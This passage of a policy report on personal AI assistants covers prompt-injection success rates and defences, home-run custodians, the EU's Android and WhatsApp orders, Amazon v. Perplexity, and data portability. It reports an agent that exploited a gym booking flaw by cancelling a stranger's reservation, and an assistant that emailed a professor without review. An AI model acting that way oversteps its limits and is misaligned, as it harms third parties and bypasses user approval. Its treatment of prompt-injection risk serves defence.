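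In the studies that Zheng and colleagues review, OpenClaw's default defences stopped an average of 17% of attacks across 47 scenarios. Attacks on a live installation succeeded 24.6% of the time, and 64% to 74% of the time once the attacker had tampered with one part of what the assistant stored. Even much better defences would leave a risk, because attackers can send many emails at almost no cost. If each hostile message had a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one in 100 worked would be 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

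### Limiting the damage

Since the user can't be sure of blocking every injected instruction, it makes sense to limit what an assistant can do after it has been fooled. Akhond and colleagues collected 543 pieces of security advice from Reddit comments. The most common advice, at 27%, was to give the assistant as little access as possible. Another 17% was about isolating it from the rest of the computer, and 10% was about asking a person for approval. An advantage of these measures is that they don't depend on the model's judgement, though how often people recommend them is weak evidence of how well they work.

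#### Narrow permissions

An assistant that can read a user's calendar but not their email cannot leak the email. Permissions have to be technical limits, such as a read-only login, because the model may not follow a written instruction to leave the email alone. Restricting access also makes the assistant less useful. The security researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer told Fortune (2026) that more access makes these systems both more interesting and more dangerous.

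#### Confirmation

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, asked 20 computer science students to do five tasks with OpenClaw. In one, OpenClaw wrote an email to a professor and sent it without showing it to the student first. Most students thought the email was adequate or good, but all 20 named sending it without review as the riskiest part of the task. On a five-point scale, their wish to approve the action averaged 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks, such as finding a file or planning a schedule.

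None of the tasks involved money, but a payment reaches someone else and is hard to undo, which seems to be what worried the students. If the assistant asked before payments and outgoing messages but rarely otherwise, people would also approve fewer requests by reflex. Some Reddit users in Ma's study complained about having to approve steps they had already authorised, while another was happy with a single rule that nothing goes out without a person's approval.

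The check on risky actions has to be outside the model. Zhu and colleagues build it into the program that runs the assistant, so a risky action cannot go ahead until the user authorises it. OpenClaw can also prompt the user before it runs commands, but according to its guide, it does not do so by default.

#### Separate accounts

For assistants shared by a company's staff, OpenClaw's guide recommends a dedicated machine, a separate browser profile and separate accounts, with no login to anyone's personal Apple or Google account. The same precautions work at home. A prepaid card with $50 on it limits a fraudulent purchase to $50, and a spending cap limits model fees. One user in Akhond's study woke to find that the assistant had been stuck retrying a task and had used about 2 million tokens in six hours. But an assistant with its own mailbox is less convenient, because the user has to forward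 it the messages it needs, such as a letter from the dentist.

### The work a platform does

| Job | Platform assistant | Assistant at home |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | The provider installs them for everyone | The user installs them and repairs whatever they break |
| Backups | The provider keeps copies | The user copies the memory, settings and login files, and has to protect the copy |
| Lost phone | The user signs in elsewhere and disconnects it | The user disconnects it at the home computer and replaces any keys it held |
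| Break-in | The provider investigates and fixes the flaw | The user contains the damage, changes every key and checks the logs |
| Complaint from a stranger | The provider can suspend the account | The stranger has to find the owner |

Updates are the most regular of these chores. OpenClaw put out 106 releases in 230 days, or about one every two days, according to Webteractive's *OpenClaw 2.0*. Users don't have to install every release, and the project also maintains a long-term version that changes less. But someone who ignored updates in January would have kept the flaw that let an attacker take over the computer with one link. Large updates carry their own risk. Version 2.0 changed how OpenClaw stores conversations, and *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) advises users to back up before updating.

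A lost phone is a more urgent problem when the assistant accepts commands through a chat app. Anyone with the unlocked phone can message the assistant as the owner, and the assistant may have access to far more than the phone does. The owner has to get to the home computer to revoke the phone's access, which is hard to do when travelling.

Complaints matter because assistants can harm people who never chose to use one. In August, Willison (2026) quoted an OpenClaw agent that had found a flaw in an Australian gym's booking system that let anyone cancel other people's reservations. The agent tested the flaw on the person at the top of a waiting list, and the cancellation went through. It was using Anthropic's Opus 4.6, so the gym could at least have complained to Anthropic. With a local model, no company could have suspended the account or corrected the behaviour for other users.

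### How users get on

Ma and colleagues have published the largest study of people's experience with OpenClaw. They collected Reddit posts from January to April 2026 and used a language model to label what each writer cared about and whether they got it. By these labels, writers got what they cared about in 54.6% of 73,093 first-person posts.

| What the writer cared about | Share who got it |
|---|---|
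| The assistant working on its own | 77.3% |
| Seeing and approving what it did | 53.9% |
| Cost | 47.9% |
| Reliability | 46.9% |
| Limits on what it could reach | 44.4% |
| Being able to use it at all | 42.8% |

The results were worse for posts about looking after the assistant. Only 29.4% of posts about the effort of supervising it, and 10.7% of those about exposure to risk, were positive in this sense. People often post because something has gone wrong, which would make these figures too low. On the other hand, people who gave up during installation may never have posted, and Reddit users who try OpenClaw probably know more about computers than most people. Those who described an easy setup often credited outside help, such as clear instructions or a hosting company.

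Pochampally's students were also more skilled than average, and the researchers had installed everything for them. The students rated OpenClaw easy to learn and strongly agreed that it had potential for normal users, but 18 of the 20 considered it riskier than a chatbot. This is decent evidence that people can use such an assistant once someone else has set it up, but it doesn't show how they would cope with running one themselves.

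Most people probably don't want the extra work. Xu and Li (2026), in *From Fragmentation to Integration*, interviewed 12 people about managing their privacy across apps and found that doing it by hand overwhelmed them. In a follow-up survey of 116 Americans, the three most popular ideas were tools in which an AI agent would do some or all of the work of cleaning up data people had already shared. Participants trusted the AI's accuracy more than their own efforts.

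Software can also do some of the upkeep. OpenClaw has a command that checks for common mistakes and fixes a few of them, and Zheng and colleagues have built a skill for non-technical users that does more. These tools should help with forgotten settings, but they are less useful after a break-in, since an attacker who controls the assistant may also control what it reports.

### Home Assistant

An assistant that does fewer things is much easier for its owner to run. Home Assistant is free, open-source software that runs on a small computer at home and controls lights, heating and other devices. Its voice control can work without any cloud service. A microphone unit, such as the project's $59 one, launched in December 2024, detects a wake word and sends the speech to the home computer. A program called Speech-to-Phrase then matches the speech to a list of sentences built from the names of the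 user's rooms and devices, such as "turn off the kitchen light". The list is short enough for a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, to respond quickly. Owners who want to phrase things more freely can run Whisper, OpenAI's open-weight speech recognition model, but they need a faster machine.

In this form, Home Assistant's voice control can't be hijacked by instructions hidden in emails or web pages because it doesn't read them. Someone shouting through an open window could still turn off the lights, so it is sensible not to give it control of the door locks.

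Setting up Home Assistant takes a hobbyist's patience but not programming skill. People who buy a ready-made box can follow a setup wizard, but they still have to connect each device, give it a name the family will use, and install monthly updates. Reaching the system from outside the house takes some knowledge of networks or a subscription from Nabu Casa, a company started by Home Assistant's founders. Home Assistant can't rebook a dentist appointment, but it shows that a household can run a useful assistant without a large company when the possible actions are few and fixed.

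### Other people in the house

Keeping data at home protects it from companies but not from whoever runs the home computer. OpenClaw stores conversation transcripts on disk, and its guide warns that anyone with access to the files can read them. If a man installs it on the family computer and his wife uses it to find a divorce lawyer, he can read the whole exchange. Separate user accounts help against a curious teenager, but not much against someone with the administrator's password.

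A shared assistant also makes it easier to watch someone. If it is connected to the family calendar, the door sensors and a joint bank account, one partner can ask when the other came home each night last month and what they spent. A partner could already search these records by hand, but that would take an evening, while the assistant can do it in seconds. OpenClaw's guide says that everyone who can message an assistant with tools should be treated as having the same power over it, and it recommends one user per machine.

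An abusive partner may also know or demand the password to a platform assistant, but the victim can at least change it from another device and ask the provider for help. With a home server, the abuser may be the administrator. This is a good reason to prefer an assistant on each person's own phone or laptop to one server for the family, even though sharing a machine is cheaper.

### Professional and local custodians

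The argument for a professional custodian is that somebody has to read security warnings the day they appear, install the fixes and help people who are locked out. Zheng and colleagues argue that non-technical users don't know the risks, can't find out what to do about them and lack the skill to do it. Clearer instructions can help with the first two problems, but many people will probably still lack the skill.

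Organizations other than Meta or OpenAI can be the custodian. Staff at the United Nations University run OpenClaw for their own users. They give each person a workspace with an isolated browser, and have added a layer that keeps injected instructions away from keys and other secrets. A library, a union or a local computer shop could offer something similar, though the university's staff had to build much of this themselves. According to OpenClaw's guide, the software isn't designed to protect people who share one installation from each other, so a custodian for 30 families would need 30 separate installations. Hosting companies already automate this kind of work.

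A small local host limits how many people a breach exposes, but not each customer's chance of being exposed. If the host were ten times as likely as Meta to suffer a break-in, each of its customers would face ten times the risk. The host's staff may also know their customers, and some people would rather let a stranger at Meta read their mail than a neighbour. Confidential computing would reduce that worry, but it makes the service harder for a small team to run.

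Customers can more easily judge whether a custodian is replaceable. If the software is open-source and the notes are in ordinary files, customers can move to another host in an afternoon, though they should change their passwords and keys afterward. Even a small, local custodian is as hard to leave as a platform if it keeps the only usable copy of the assistant's memory.

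## Legal rights for rival assistants to reach phones, messages and websites

However private an assistant is, it can't rebook a dentist appointment if it is blocked from the phone's calendar, the messaging app and the dentist's website. Its owner would have to copy text between them by hand, and most people would soon return to the assistant that came with the phone. Companies that control phones, messaging services and shops can therefore defeat a rival assistant without building a better one. The sixth premise, that law and public money will not change this, implies that these companies will remain free to do so.

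Regulators and judges have begun to act in three disputes, each under a different law. The European Commission has ordered Google to open Android to rival assistants under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), and has used general competition law to make Meta readmit rival chatbots to WhatsApp. In the United States, an appeals court has so far refused to let Amazon use an anti-hacking law against the AI company Perplexity. The European orders require companies to give access, whereas the American ruling only removes one legal means of blocking an assistant that already has it.

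### The Android decision

The DMA places duties on gatekeepers, the large platform companies that the Commission designates. One is interoperability, which means letting rivals' products use the same functions of a phone or service as the gatekeeper's products. In January 2026 the Commission began to work out what this requires of Google for AI assistants, and on July 16 it adopted a binding decision. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 Android features in four groups. Google may require rivals to obtain a certificate before using five of these features.

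| Group | Feature | What a rival assistant will be able to do | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Home button | Open when the user holds the button down | No |
| Invocation | Wake phrase | Respond to its own phrase, even with the screen off | No |
| Context | Apps' stored data | Search, in one place, what apps and the user have agreed to share | Yes |
| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Use the screen, location and similar signals to make unprompted suggestions | Yes |
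| Context | Ambient data | Receive live data from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Actions | Structured integration | Do tasks that apps offer to assistants, such as sending a message | Yes |
| Actions | Screen automation | Operate apps in a separate window, as a person would | Yes |
| Actions | System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
| Resources | Android's on-device models | Use Gemini Nano with the same performance as Google's services | No |
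| Resources | Other on-device models | Install and run its own models on the same terms as Google's | No |
| Resources | Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

Google must provide all of this for free, on every manufacturer's Android phones, with documentation and technical help. It can't reserve a feature for the user's default assistant or add needless steps to the settings. If it gives Gemini a new function within one of the 11 features, rivals must get it at the same time. The changes are due with Android 18, and by August 1, 2027 at the latest. Google has until August 1, 2028 to let several wake phrases work at once, so that a user could call one assistant for shopping and another for work.

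The decision would help the eight-person company in the earlier example a great deal. From August 2027, its customer could hold down the home button with her sister's message on the screen and open the company's assistant instead of Google's tools. The assistant could then read the message and send a reply through Google's Messages app, one of eight Google apps that the decision covers. The assistant may need a certificate to send the reply, though not to open.

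Device assistants have the most to gain from the last group. An assistant that runs its own model on a phone competes with every other app for RAM and processor time, and Android may suspend it when it is off screen. The decision entitles it to the same hardware resources and background running as Google's models. It can also share its model with other apps, which matters on a phone with 8 GB of RAM, where two copies would hardly fit. Scott Morton had listed Gemini Nano among the things Google kept for itself, but the Commission describes it as already open to other developers and promises them equal performance. A small company that uses Gemini Nano pays nothing for inference but depends on Google for its model.

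These legal rights do not make phones more powerful. The Commission says its measures require nothing beyond what devices can already do, so small models will run as slowly on phones as before.

### Google as examiner

The certificates are the most disputed part of the decision. The Commission allows them because the features are sensitive, but Google may set only objective, non-discriminatory conditions on privacy, security and integrity. Google must publish draft terms for consultation by February 1, 2027 and final terms by May 1, when applications open. Each assessment can take no more than four weeks, and both Google and independent bodies can issue certificates.

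Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary, argues that this returns to Google much of the control the decision took away. The five features are close to the ones a rival most needs, since they cover what an assistant can learn about its user and what it can do for them. Google approves the independent certifiers, can revoke certificates and appoints the body that hears appeals. It can also temporarily suspend an assistant if it has a "consistent body of evidence" of serious and immediate harm to users, but the measures do not specify how strong that evidence must be.

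Some of the conditions are hard to measure. An assistant may have to show "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let it act on a user's intent by itself, and its developer may have to show that the developer keeps up with new AI vulnerabilities. The reasoning condition could be a particular problem for assistants that run on the device. A 4-billion-parameter model on a phone might be able to send a text message and still fail a test Google designed with Gemini in mind.

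The commentary also argues that the decision is hard to reconcile with the Commission's treatment of Apple. In March 2025 the Commission told Apple how to open the iPhone to other companies' connected devices, under the same article of the DMA. It said then that a gatekeeper could not choose which third parties benefit, and that trust was too subjective a reason to refuse them. The commentary's more plausible explanation for the change is that the Commission considers AI agents riskier than connected devices.

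That explanation seems sufficient. An assistant that can operate a banking app is more dangerous than a pair of headphones, and without any checks a criminal could publish a fake assistant and ask for every permission. This danger justifies having someone examine assistants, but it doesn't justify giving Google that role. A certifier that Google could neither appoint nor dismiss would protect users equally well with less of a conflict of interest.

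Outsiders will also find it harder to check Google's progress than under the draft of April 2026. The draft required Google to supply public versions of five kinds of report as they fell due. The final decision requires this for only one kind, and Google need not supply the others until the Commission asks. In several places the Commission replaced a duty to provide a particular programming interface with a duty to provide the same ability by any means. Programmers can test an interface easily, but proving that a rival's assistant works as well as Gemini is much harder. But Google could have complied with the draft by publishing an interface that worked badly, and a duty to deliver the result makes that harder to excuse.

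### Google's appeal and the search-data order

Google is contesting the decision and confirmed on September 29, 2026 that it had filed challenges at the EU General Court in Luxembourg, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. Oliver Bethell, Google's senior director for competition, says the Android changes would "weaken vital security protections", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*. Google also argues that Android is already open, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). Users can install other assistants, but those assistants cannot respond to a voice command when the screen is off. *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search* (Sood, 2026) lists voice activation of an assistant such as ChatGPT among the changes users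 could eventually see.

The security objection has some merit, because an assistant that reads messages and operates apps is exposed to prompt injection. But Gemini is exposed too, so the question is whether other developers defend against it as well as Google does, which the certificates are meant to test. A challenge in Luxembourg does not suspend a Commission decision unless the court orders it, so for now Google has to keep preparing for 2027. The decision itself carries no fine, and if Google missed the deadline, the Commission would have to open a separate non-compliance investigation.

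The appeal also covers a second order from the same day, on search data. Assistants need web search, but rival search engines lack Google's record of queries and clicks, which Google uses to learn which results people want. According to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), Google must share, from January 2027, the same data it collects to improve its own search. Both search engines and chatbots that offer search can apply for the data. Recipients pay a price set by a formula, and Google can assess beforehand whether a recipient poses serious security or data-protection risks.

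Google's privacy objection is stronger for search data than for Android. A phone user chooses an assistant and consents to what it may access, but nobody who typed a medical worry into Google in 2026 chose to pass it to another company. To protect these people, the Commission worked with privacy experts to develop several layers of anonymisation, which it may revise. Unusual queries are the hardest to anonymise because they can identify the person who typed them even without a name. Whether Google is right depends on how well the method handles such queries, which outside researchers will be able to judge better once sharing starts. The order could still help private assistants indirectly, since an assistant that runs at home has to send its web searches to a search engine, and the Commission hopes that better data will strengthen the privacy-focused ones.

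### Apple and Siri

Apple is also in a dispute with the EU, over Siri. The DMA entitles rivals to the functions that a gatekeeper's own services use, so the more Siri can do on an iPhone, the more Apple has to open to them. Apple can avoid this by not offering a function in the EU at all, as it did in 2024 when it kept its first Apple Intelligence features off European iPhones and blamed the DMA.

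Apple can satisfy a rule about equal treatment by withholding a feature, but users then get less than they would have had. Apple also has a reason not to do this, because European customers pay full price for a phone that does less, and Google may be offering the same function on Android. Apple's threat to withhold a feature is therefore more credible for a minor one than for a much better Siri. If the Commission specifies what Apple must provide to rival assistants, it will have to choose between its strict approach to Apple in 2025 and the certificates it allowed Google in 2026, which Apple will presumably ask for.

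### Chatbots on WhatsApp

WhatsApp lets businesses message customers through a special interface, and AI companies used it to offer chatbots such as ChatGPT as contacts. In October 2025 Meta changed the interface's terms to ban general-purpose chatbots, while its own Meta AI stayed in the app. Meta later replaced the ban with a fee, and on June 9, 2026 the Commission ordered it to restore free access.

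A fee can exclude rivals almost as well as a ban. If Meta charged 5 cents a message, a chatbot that sent each user 20 messages a day would cost its provider $30 a month per user in fees. That is more than a ChatGPT Plus subscription, whereas the small hosted model in the earlier comparison cost about $11 a year to run. Meta AI would have no such disadvantage, because any fee it paid would go to Meta itself. The Commission's insistence on free access, both here and on Android, therefore matters more to a small company than to OpenAI, which could afford to pay for a while.

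The order does less for privacy. A chatbot on WhatsApp is a contact that the user messages, so its provider receives whatever the user types. The chatbot also has no access to the user's other chats, which an assistant would need to notice, for example, that a sister had asked about Sunday lunch. Europeans can choose which company reads their questions, but mainly from among cloud services.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

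Websites raise a different problem because the shop itself, rather than a gatekeeper, decides whom to serve. Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional AI Assistant that can search Amazon, compare products and place orders from the user's account. Before the launch, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome. Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it, and Amazon sued in November 2025.

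Amazon's case against Perplexity relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and on a similar Californian law. The CFAA punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. On March 9, 2026, federal district judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction. She found that Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts with its users' permission but without Amazon's, and that Amazon's permission was what counted. *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) explains that the injunction never took effect because of stays pending the appeal.

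On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned it. The judges looked closely at the path the data takes, which WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out:

1. The browser on the user's computer fetches a page from Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
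3. Perplexity's servers send back an instruction, such as which button to press.
4. The Assistant carries it out in the user's browser, which sends the resulting request to Amazon.

The court held that the user accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help, because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. It also rejected the idea that Perplexity gains access through the Assistant, because the law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, meaning a person, and the Assistant is a tool. The judges added that courts should read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour, and that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminals.

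The outcome was not obvious. At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested another analogy, in which the user hands Perplexity a key and Perplexity walks in, according to a report carried by Stockopedia. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said. The digital-rights group EFF, which had filed a brief supporting Perplexity, welcomed the result and argued that big companies too often use the CFAA to intimidate newcomers who make tools for users.

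The court was also unconvinced that Amazon would suffer irreparable harm. Amazon's evidence was that the Assistant might not pick the best price or product, and Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the court considered this weak and abstract. Perplexity had argued that Amazon's real worry was shoppers seeing fewer advertisements. Amazon denied this and said it feared a "degraded shopping experience", according to FindLaw. Amazon could have both concerns, since an assistant that skips sponsored results could reduce its advertising revenue and also choose the wrong product.

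#### What Amazon can still do

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling and called the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case has returned to the district court. Because the appeal concerned only a preliminary injunction, the judges assessed whether Amazon was likely to succeed and did not decide the case.

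Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon has since shifted from hacking law to contract law, and that its amended complaint, filed on September 21, accuses Perplexity of giving the Ninth Circuit a false account of its own servers. The judges relied on the absence of any direct connection between the two companies' servers, so proof of one would undermine much of their reasoning.

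Contract claims can succeed even when CFAA claims fail. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) notes that hiQ, which collected public LinkedIn profiles, won on the CFAA at the Ninth Circuit in 2022. A district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the dispute ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ. WSGR Data Advisor lists other possible claims, including interference with Amazon's property or contracts and evasion of technical protections under copyright law.

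Users may be the easiest targets. The Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, which bind customers. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, praises the ruling, but Eric Goldman, whose blog published the piece, asks what it means for Perplexity's users if they are the ones who access Amazon. Amazon is unlikely to sue a customer over a small purchase, but it could close their account, as Resy has threatened to do with people who use automated agents. A customer with years of orders and a Prime subscription might give up the assistant rather than risk losing the account.

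### Assistants that browse from a data centre

Unlike Comet, Muse and Dots browse from their providers' computers, so a shop receives the request from Meta or OpenAI, and the user's device can be off at the time.

The closest precedent is *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures let people manage several social networks in one place. As Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains, the Ninth Circuit held that Facebook could revoke the company's access even though users had given it their passwords, and that continuing to access the site after a cease-and-desist letter violated the CFAA. The judges in Perplexity's case left that ruling in place but distinguished it, mainly because Power Ventures' own systems had dealt with Facebook directly.

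On these facts, Muse looks more like Power Ventures than Comet. Amazon asked Meta to remove its shop from Muse, and Meta declined. Amazon also says Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta says the agent cannot see them, but Meta still stores them.

Meta could credibly argue that the Assistant is a tool wherever it runs, and that a virtual machine serving one person is effectively that person's computer. Goldman mentions an older copyright case, *Cablevision*, in which customers recorded television programmes on the cable company's equipment. The court treated the customers as making the copies because they pressed the button. The worry about criminalising users would also apply to someone who uses Muse to buy a kettle. And the court in *Power Ventures* assumed, with little analysis, that the company had accessed Facebook's computers. Even so, Ropes & Gray and Cooley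 both tell developers that the risk is lower if the user's device makes the connection.

The table applies the reasoning to five arrangements.

| Assistant | Computer that contacts the shop | Company, besides the shop, that can read the page | Position under the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | The user's | Perplexity | The user has access, not Perplexity |
| OpenClaw at home with a cloud model | The user's | The model's provider | Much like Comet |
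| OpenClaw at home with a local model | The user's | None | The user has access, and no AI company is involved |
| Muse or Dots | The provider's | Meta or OpenAI | Undecided, and closer to *Power Ventures* |
| An assistant that a library hosts for its members | The library's | The library, unless the software prevents it | Undecided, and closer to *Power Ventures* |

The ruling thus favours people who run an assistant at home, whether or not they keep their data there. It favours Comet even though Comet sends Perplexity a picture of the page, because the court asked which computer made the connection, not who read the result. Small custodians are at a disadvantage. The eight-person company in the earlier example rebooks appointments from a browser on its own server, so it faces the same legal uncertainty as Meta but has fewer legal resources. It could reduce the risk by moving the browser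 to the customer's phone or laptop, but errands would then stop when the device is off.

The ruling also doesn't oblige a shop to let assistants in. Amazon is still free to detect and block them by technical means, and Meta's size did not protect Muse from that. An assistant running at home is harder to detect because its requests come from the household's ordinary connection, but if it hides that it is an assistant, the shop has a better argument for closing the account. The Android decision will let certified assistants operate other companies' apps on the phone, but it binds Google, not Amazon, which can still set terms for its own app.

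### Which assistants benefit

Large AI companies will probably gain the most from these measures, at least at first. Many ChatGPT users carry Android phones, where Gemini has had better access to the phone's features. Once users can activate ChatGPT with its own voice phrase and have it operate other apps, some of them will stop using Gemini for those things. That reduces Google's power over the phone, but the data and the money go to another large company. The same is true of free access to WhatsApp, and a firm with eight employees may not be able to afford the search data.

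Small providers and device assistants, though, gain access they could not have bought. OpenAI might have struck a deal with a phone maker, as Google did with Apple over Siri's models, but a company with a few thousand customers had no such option. From August 2027 it can use the same 11 features for free. An open-source project could too, if an organisation behind it can meet Google's conditions on the developer's policies and processes. The draft terms in February may show whether a hobbyist who modifies the project's code keeps the certificate.

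These rights depend on where people live. The Commission's orders protect people in the EU, where about 60% of mobile users have an Android phone. Google could extend the changes elsewhere to avoid maintaining two versions of Android, but it has no duty to, and its appeal suggests it would rather not. Americans have only the Ninth Circuit's ruling, which concerns websites and doesn't give them the right to open a rival assistant by holding down the home button.

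On the sixth premise, the law has already changed what rival assistants are allowed to do, earlier than sceptics might have expected, but almost none of that change has reached phones yet. An assistant installed today is as restricted on Android as it was before July. Courts could still overturn the orders, or Google's certification terms could narrow them.

### More access and more data

Rights of access also increase the data that assistants can collect. Under the Android decision, a rival can receive the live microphone and camera feed, the contents of the screen, the user's location and whatever apps have agreed to share. If a user gives these permissions to two rival assistants as well as Gemini, three companies receive this data instead of one. Rivals do not need a certificate to receive the live feeds, although Google must apply the same rules on consent and awareness to them as to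 itself.

The Commission leaves the decision to users, who must consent to each feature for each assistant they install. The EU's general data-protection law applies to whatever the assistant collects. This protects someone who chooses a private assistant and refuses the rest. It works less well for people who approve requests without thinking, and it does nothing for others whose messages appear on the user's screen and who have not agreed to any of it. The Commission also forbids Google to burden rivals with unnecessary friction, because warning screens can easily scare users off, but a well-placed warning also makes some people stop and think.

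Reserving these functions for Google would not keep the data private, since Google's services already use them. Google objects to other companies having the same access. How much more data is collected therefore depends on which kind of assistant uses the new rights. A platform assistant would send much of the feed to its servers, while a device assistant could read the same screen, work out the reply to the sister on the phone and send only the message. The decision gives both the same access, and none of the safeguards the Commission lists would speed up certification for an assistant that keeps the data on the phone.

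## Data portability, limits on data use and duties of loyalty

Even if Google lets rival assistants into Android, someone who switches to one loses the memory her old assistant stored. The Android decision also leaves limits on what the new provider does with what it learns about her to other laws. Data portability would let her transfer her stored memory to the new assistant. Limits on data use restrict what a provider may do with data it already has. A duty of loyalty requires a provider to put users' interests ahead of its own when it handles their data or acts for them.

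The EU already has portability rights and some limits on data use. A duty of loyalty written for AI assistants is still only a proposal, most prominently in a bill before the US Senate. The sixth premise therefore depends partly on how much the existing rights help someone who uses an assistant, and partly on whether a duty of loyalty would work.

### Two portability rights

Article 20 of the GDPR, the EU's general data-protection law, lets people get a machine-readable copy of the personal data they have provided to a company and pass it to another company. It applies when the company processes the data automatically, either with the person's consent or to perform a contract with them. Both OpenAI and Google must comply with it.

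Article 6(9) of the DMA applies only to gatekeepers, but its requirements are stricter. Users can authorise another company to receive their data free of charge, continuously and in real time. Draft guidelines (2025) from the European Commission and the EDPB, the board of Europe's data-protection authorities, describe how this should work. If the customer of the eight-person company let its assistant follow her Google searches, Google would have to pass on each new search as soon as possible. She could keep this going for as long as she has an account, and Google could remind her of it no more than once every three months. The final guidelines are due by the end of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission to publish guidelines on relationship between DMA and GDPR* (2026).

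The Commission does not appear to have applied Article 6(9) to any AI assistant yet. The DMA's list of services includes "virtual assistants", which could cover ChatGPT or Claude, according to the law firm Hausfeld's *Regulating artificial intelligence*. But the Commission's April 2026 review of the DMA did not add generative AI to the list, Tech Policy Press reports. In June, Crofts (2026) reported in *AI assistants face EU review for possible 'gatekeeper' designation* that large companies were giving the Commission figures on how many people use their assistants.

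ChatGPT's designation on August 31 came under a different law, the Digital Services Act. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the designation subjects ChatGPT's search function to risk assessments, independent audits and transparency reports. The designation gives users no new right to move their data.

### Does an assistant's guess belong to its user?

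Chatbots keep two kinds of memory, according to *Tracking Conversations* (2026), a study of what chatbots expose about their users. Saved memories are things the user asked the chatbot to remember, while reference memories are things the provider's software inferred from past chats. Users can typically view and delete individual saved memories, but can only switch reference memories on or off.

Portability law makes a similar distinction. PANELFIT's *Right to data portability* explains that Article 20 does not cover inferred data, and the draft guidelines also exclude it from Article 6(9). The table applies both articles to data an assistant might have stored.

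| Stored item | Article 20 | Article 6(9), if it applied to the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| "Remember that I'm vegetarian" | Yes | Yes |
| A record of the restaurants the user had it book | Probably | Yes |
| A message from her sister that the user pasted in | Only as far as it concerns the user | Yes |
| A guess that the user is short of money | No | No |

Legiscope points out that inferences excluded from the right to data portability may still fall under the right of access in Article 15 of the GDPR. A user can therefore ask to see what an assistant has inferred about her, and could then type it into the next assistant herself.

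Inferences about a user can be wrong, and the provider did the work of making them, so there are decent reasons to exclude them from portability requirements. But they are much of what makes a year-old assistant better than a new one. Muse's hourly notes on its user's goals and relationships are largely inferences, and Meta lets users export them, which appears to be more than either article would require.

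Article 6(9) requires a gatekeeper to hand over other people's personal data, such as the sister's message, if it is part of what the user provided, although the gatekeeper should offer tools for leaving such data out. The company that receives the message then has duties to the sister under the GDPR. A user who keeps the message at home for purely personal purposes has no such duties.

### What the import tools move

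AI companies have built switching tools because they want each other's customers. Google's *Make the switch* (2026) announced one for Gemini in March. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, users copy a prompt from Gemini, paste it into their old assistant, and paste the answer back into Gemini. They can also upload exported ChatGPT or Claude chats, up to 5 GB at a time. Anthropic offers memory import and export on all Claude plans. According to the software company Hjarni, Anthropic calls the import experimental and warns that Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work.

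The old assistant writes the summary in both cases, so the summary may include inferences that portability law leaves out. But it may also omit things, and a user who cannot view the assistant's individual memories has no way to check. The old provider could train its model to refuse to write the summary. Logins, spending limits and permissions do not transfer, and for an assistant that runs errands, they take the most work to replace.

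Importing chats copies them without deleting the originals, so two companies have the data. Google says it uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training AI models. Someone who had turned off training in ChatGPT could therefore expose years of old conversations to training at Google unless they also manage the settings there. People seem to want help with the data they leave behind. One of the three most popular ideas in Xu and Li's survey was an agent that periodically checks whether someone's preferences have changed and adjusts what they have already shared.

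In April 2026 Google was not offering the import tools in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, where people have some of the strongest legal rights to portability. Americans had the tools because companies were competing with each other, and portability law had not yet produced an equivalent in Europe.

Transferred memory also has to work with the new model. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) tested memory when an agent changes models. Memory stored as a graph, which links items such as a person and their dentist, transferred well. Memory that software searches by comparing lists of numbers did worse, since two models can represent the same sentence with different numbers. In a test of one such system, the search missed 40% of the time, and mixing equal numbers of old and new entries also reduced performance. With the full conversation history, the researchers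 could repair the memory when switching models in one direction but not the other. These results come from particular set-ups, but they suggest that a file can be machine-readable, as Article 20 requires, and still be of limited use to the next assistant.

### One agent with everything

Portability can also help people combine data that no single company has in full. Amazon has records of what someone buys and YouTube has records of what they watch, but only the person can legally and practically combine them. Wang and colleagues, whose shopping experiment showed a small gain from combining data, also tested the approach on videos. An agent suggested 20 YouTube videos to each participant. Half matched what the person already watched, and half were guesses at interests they had never shown on YouTube. Participants then judged the videos without knowing what data the agent had used.

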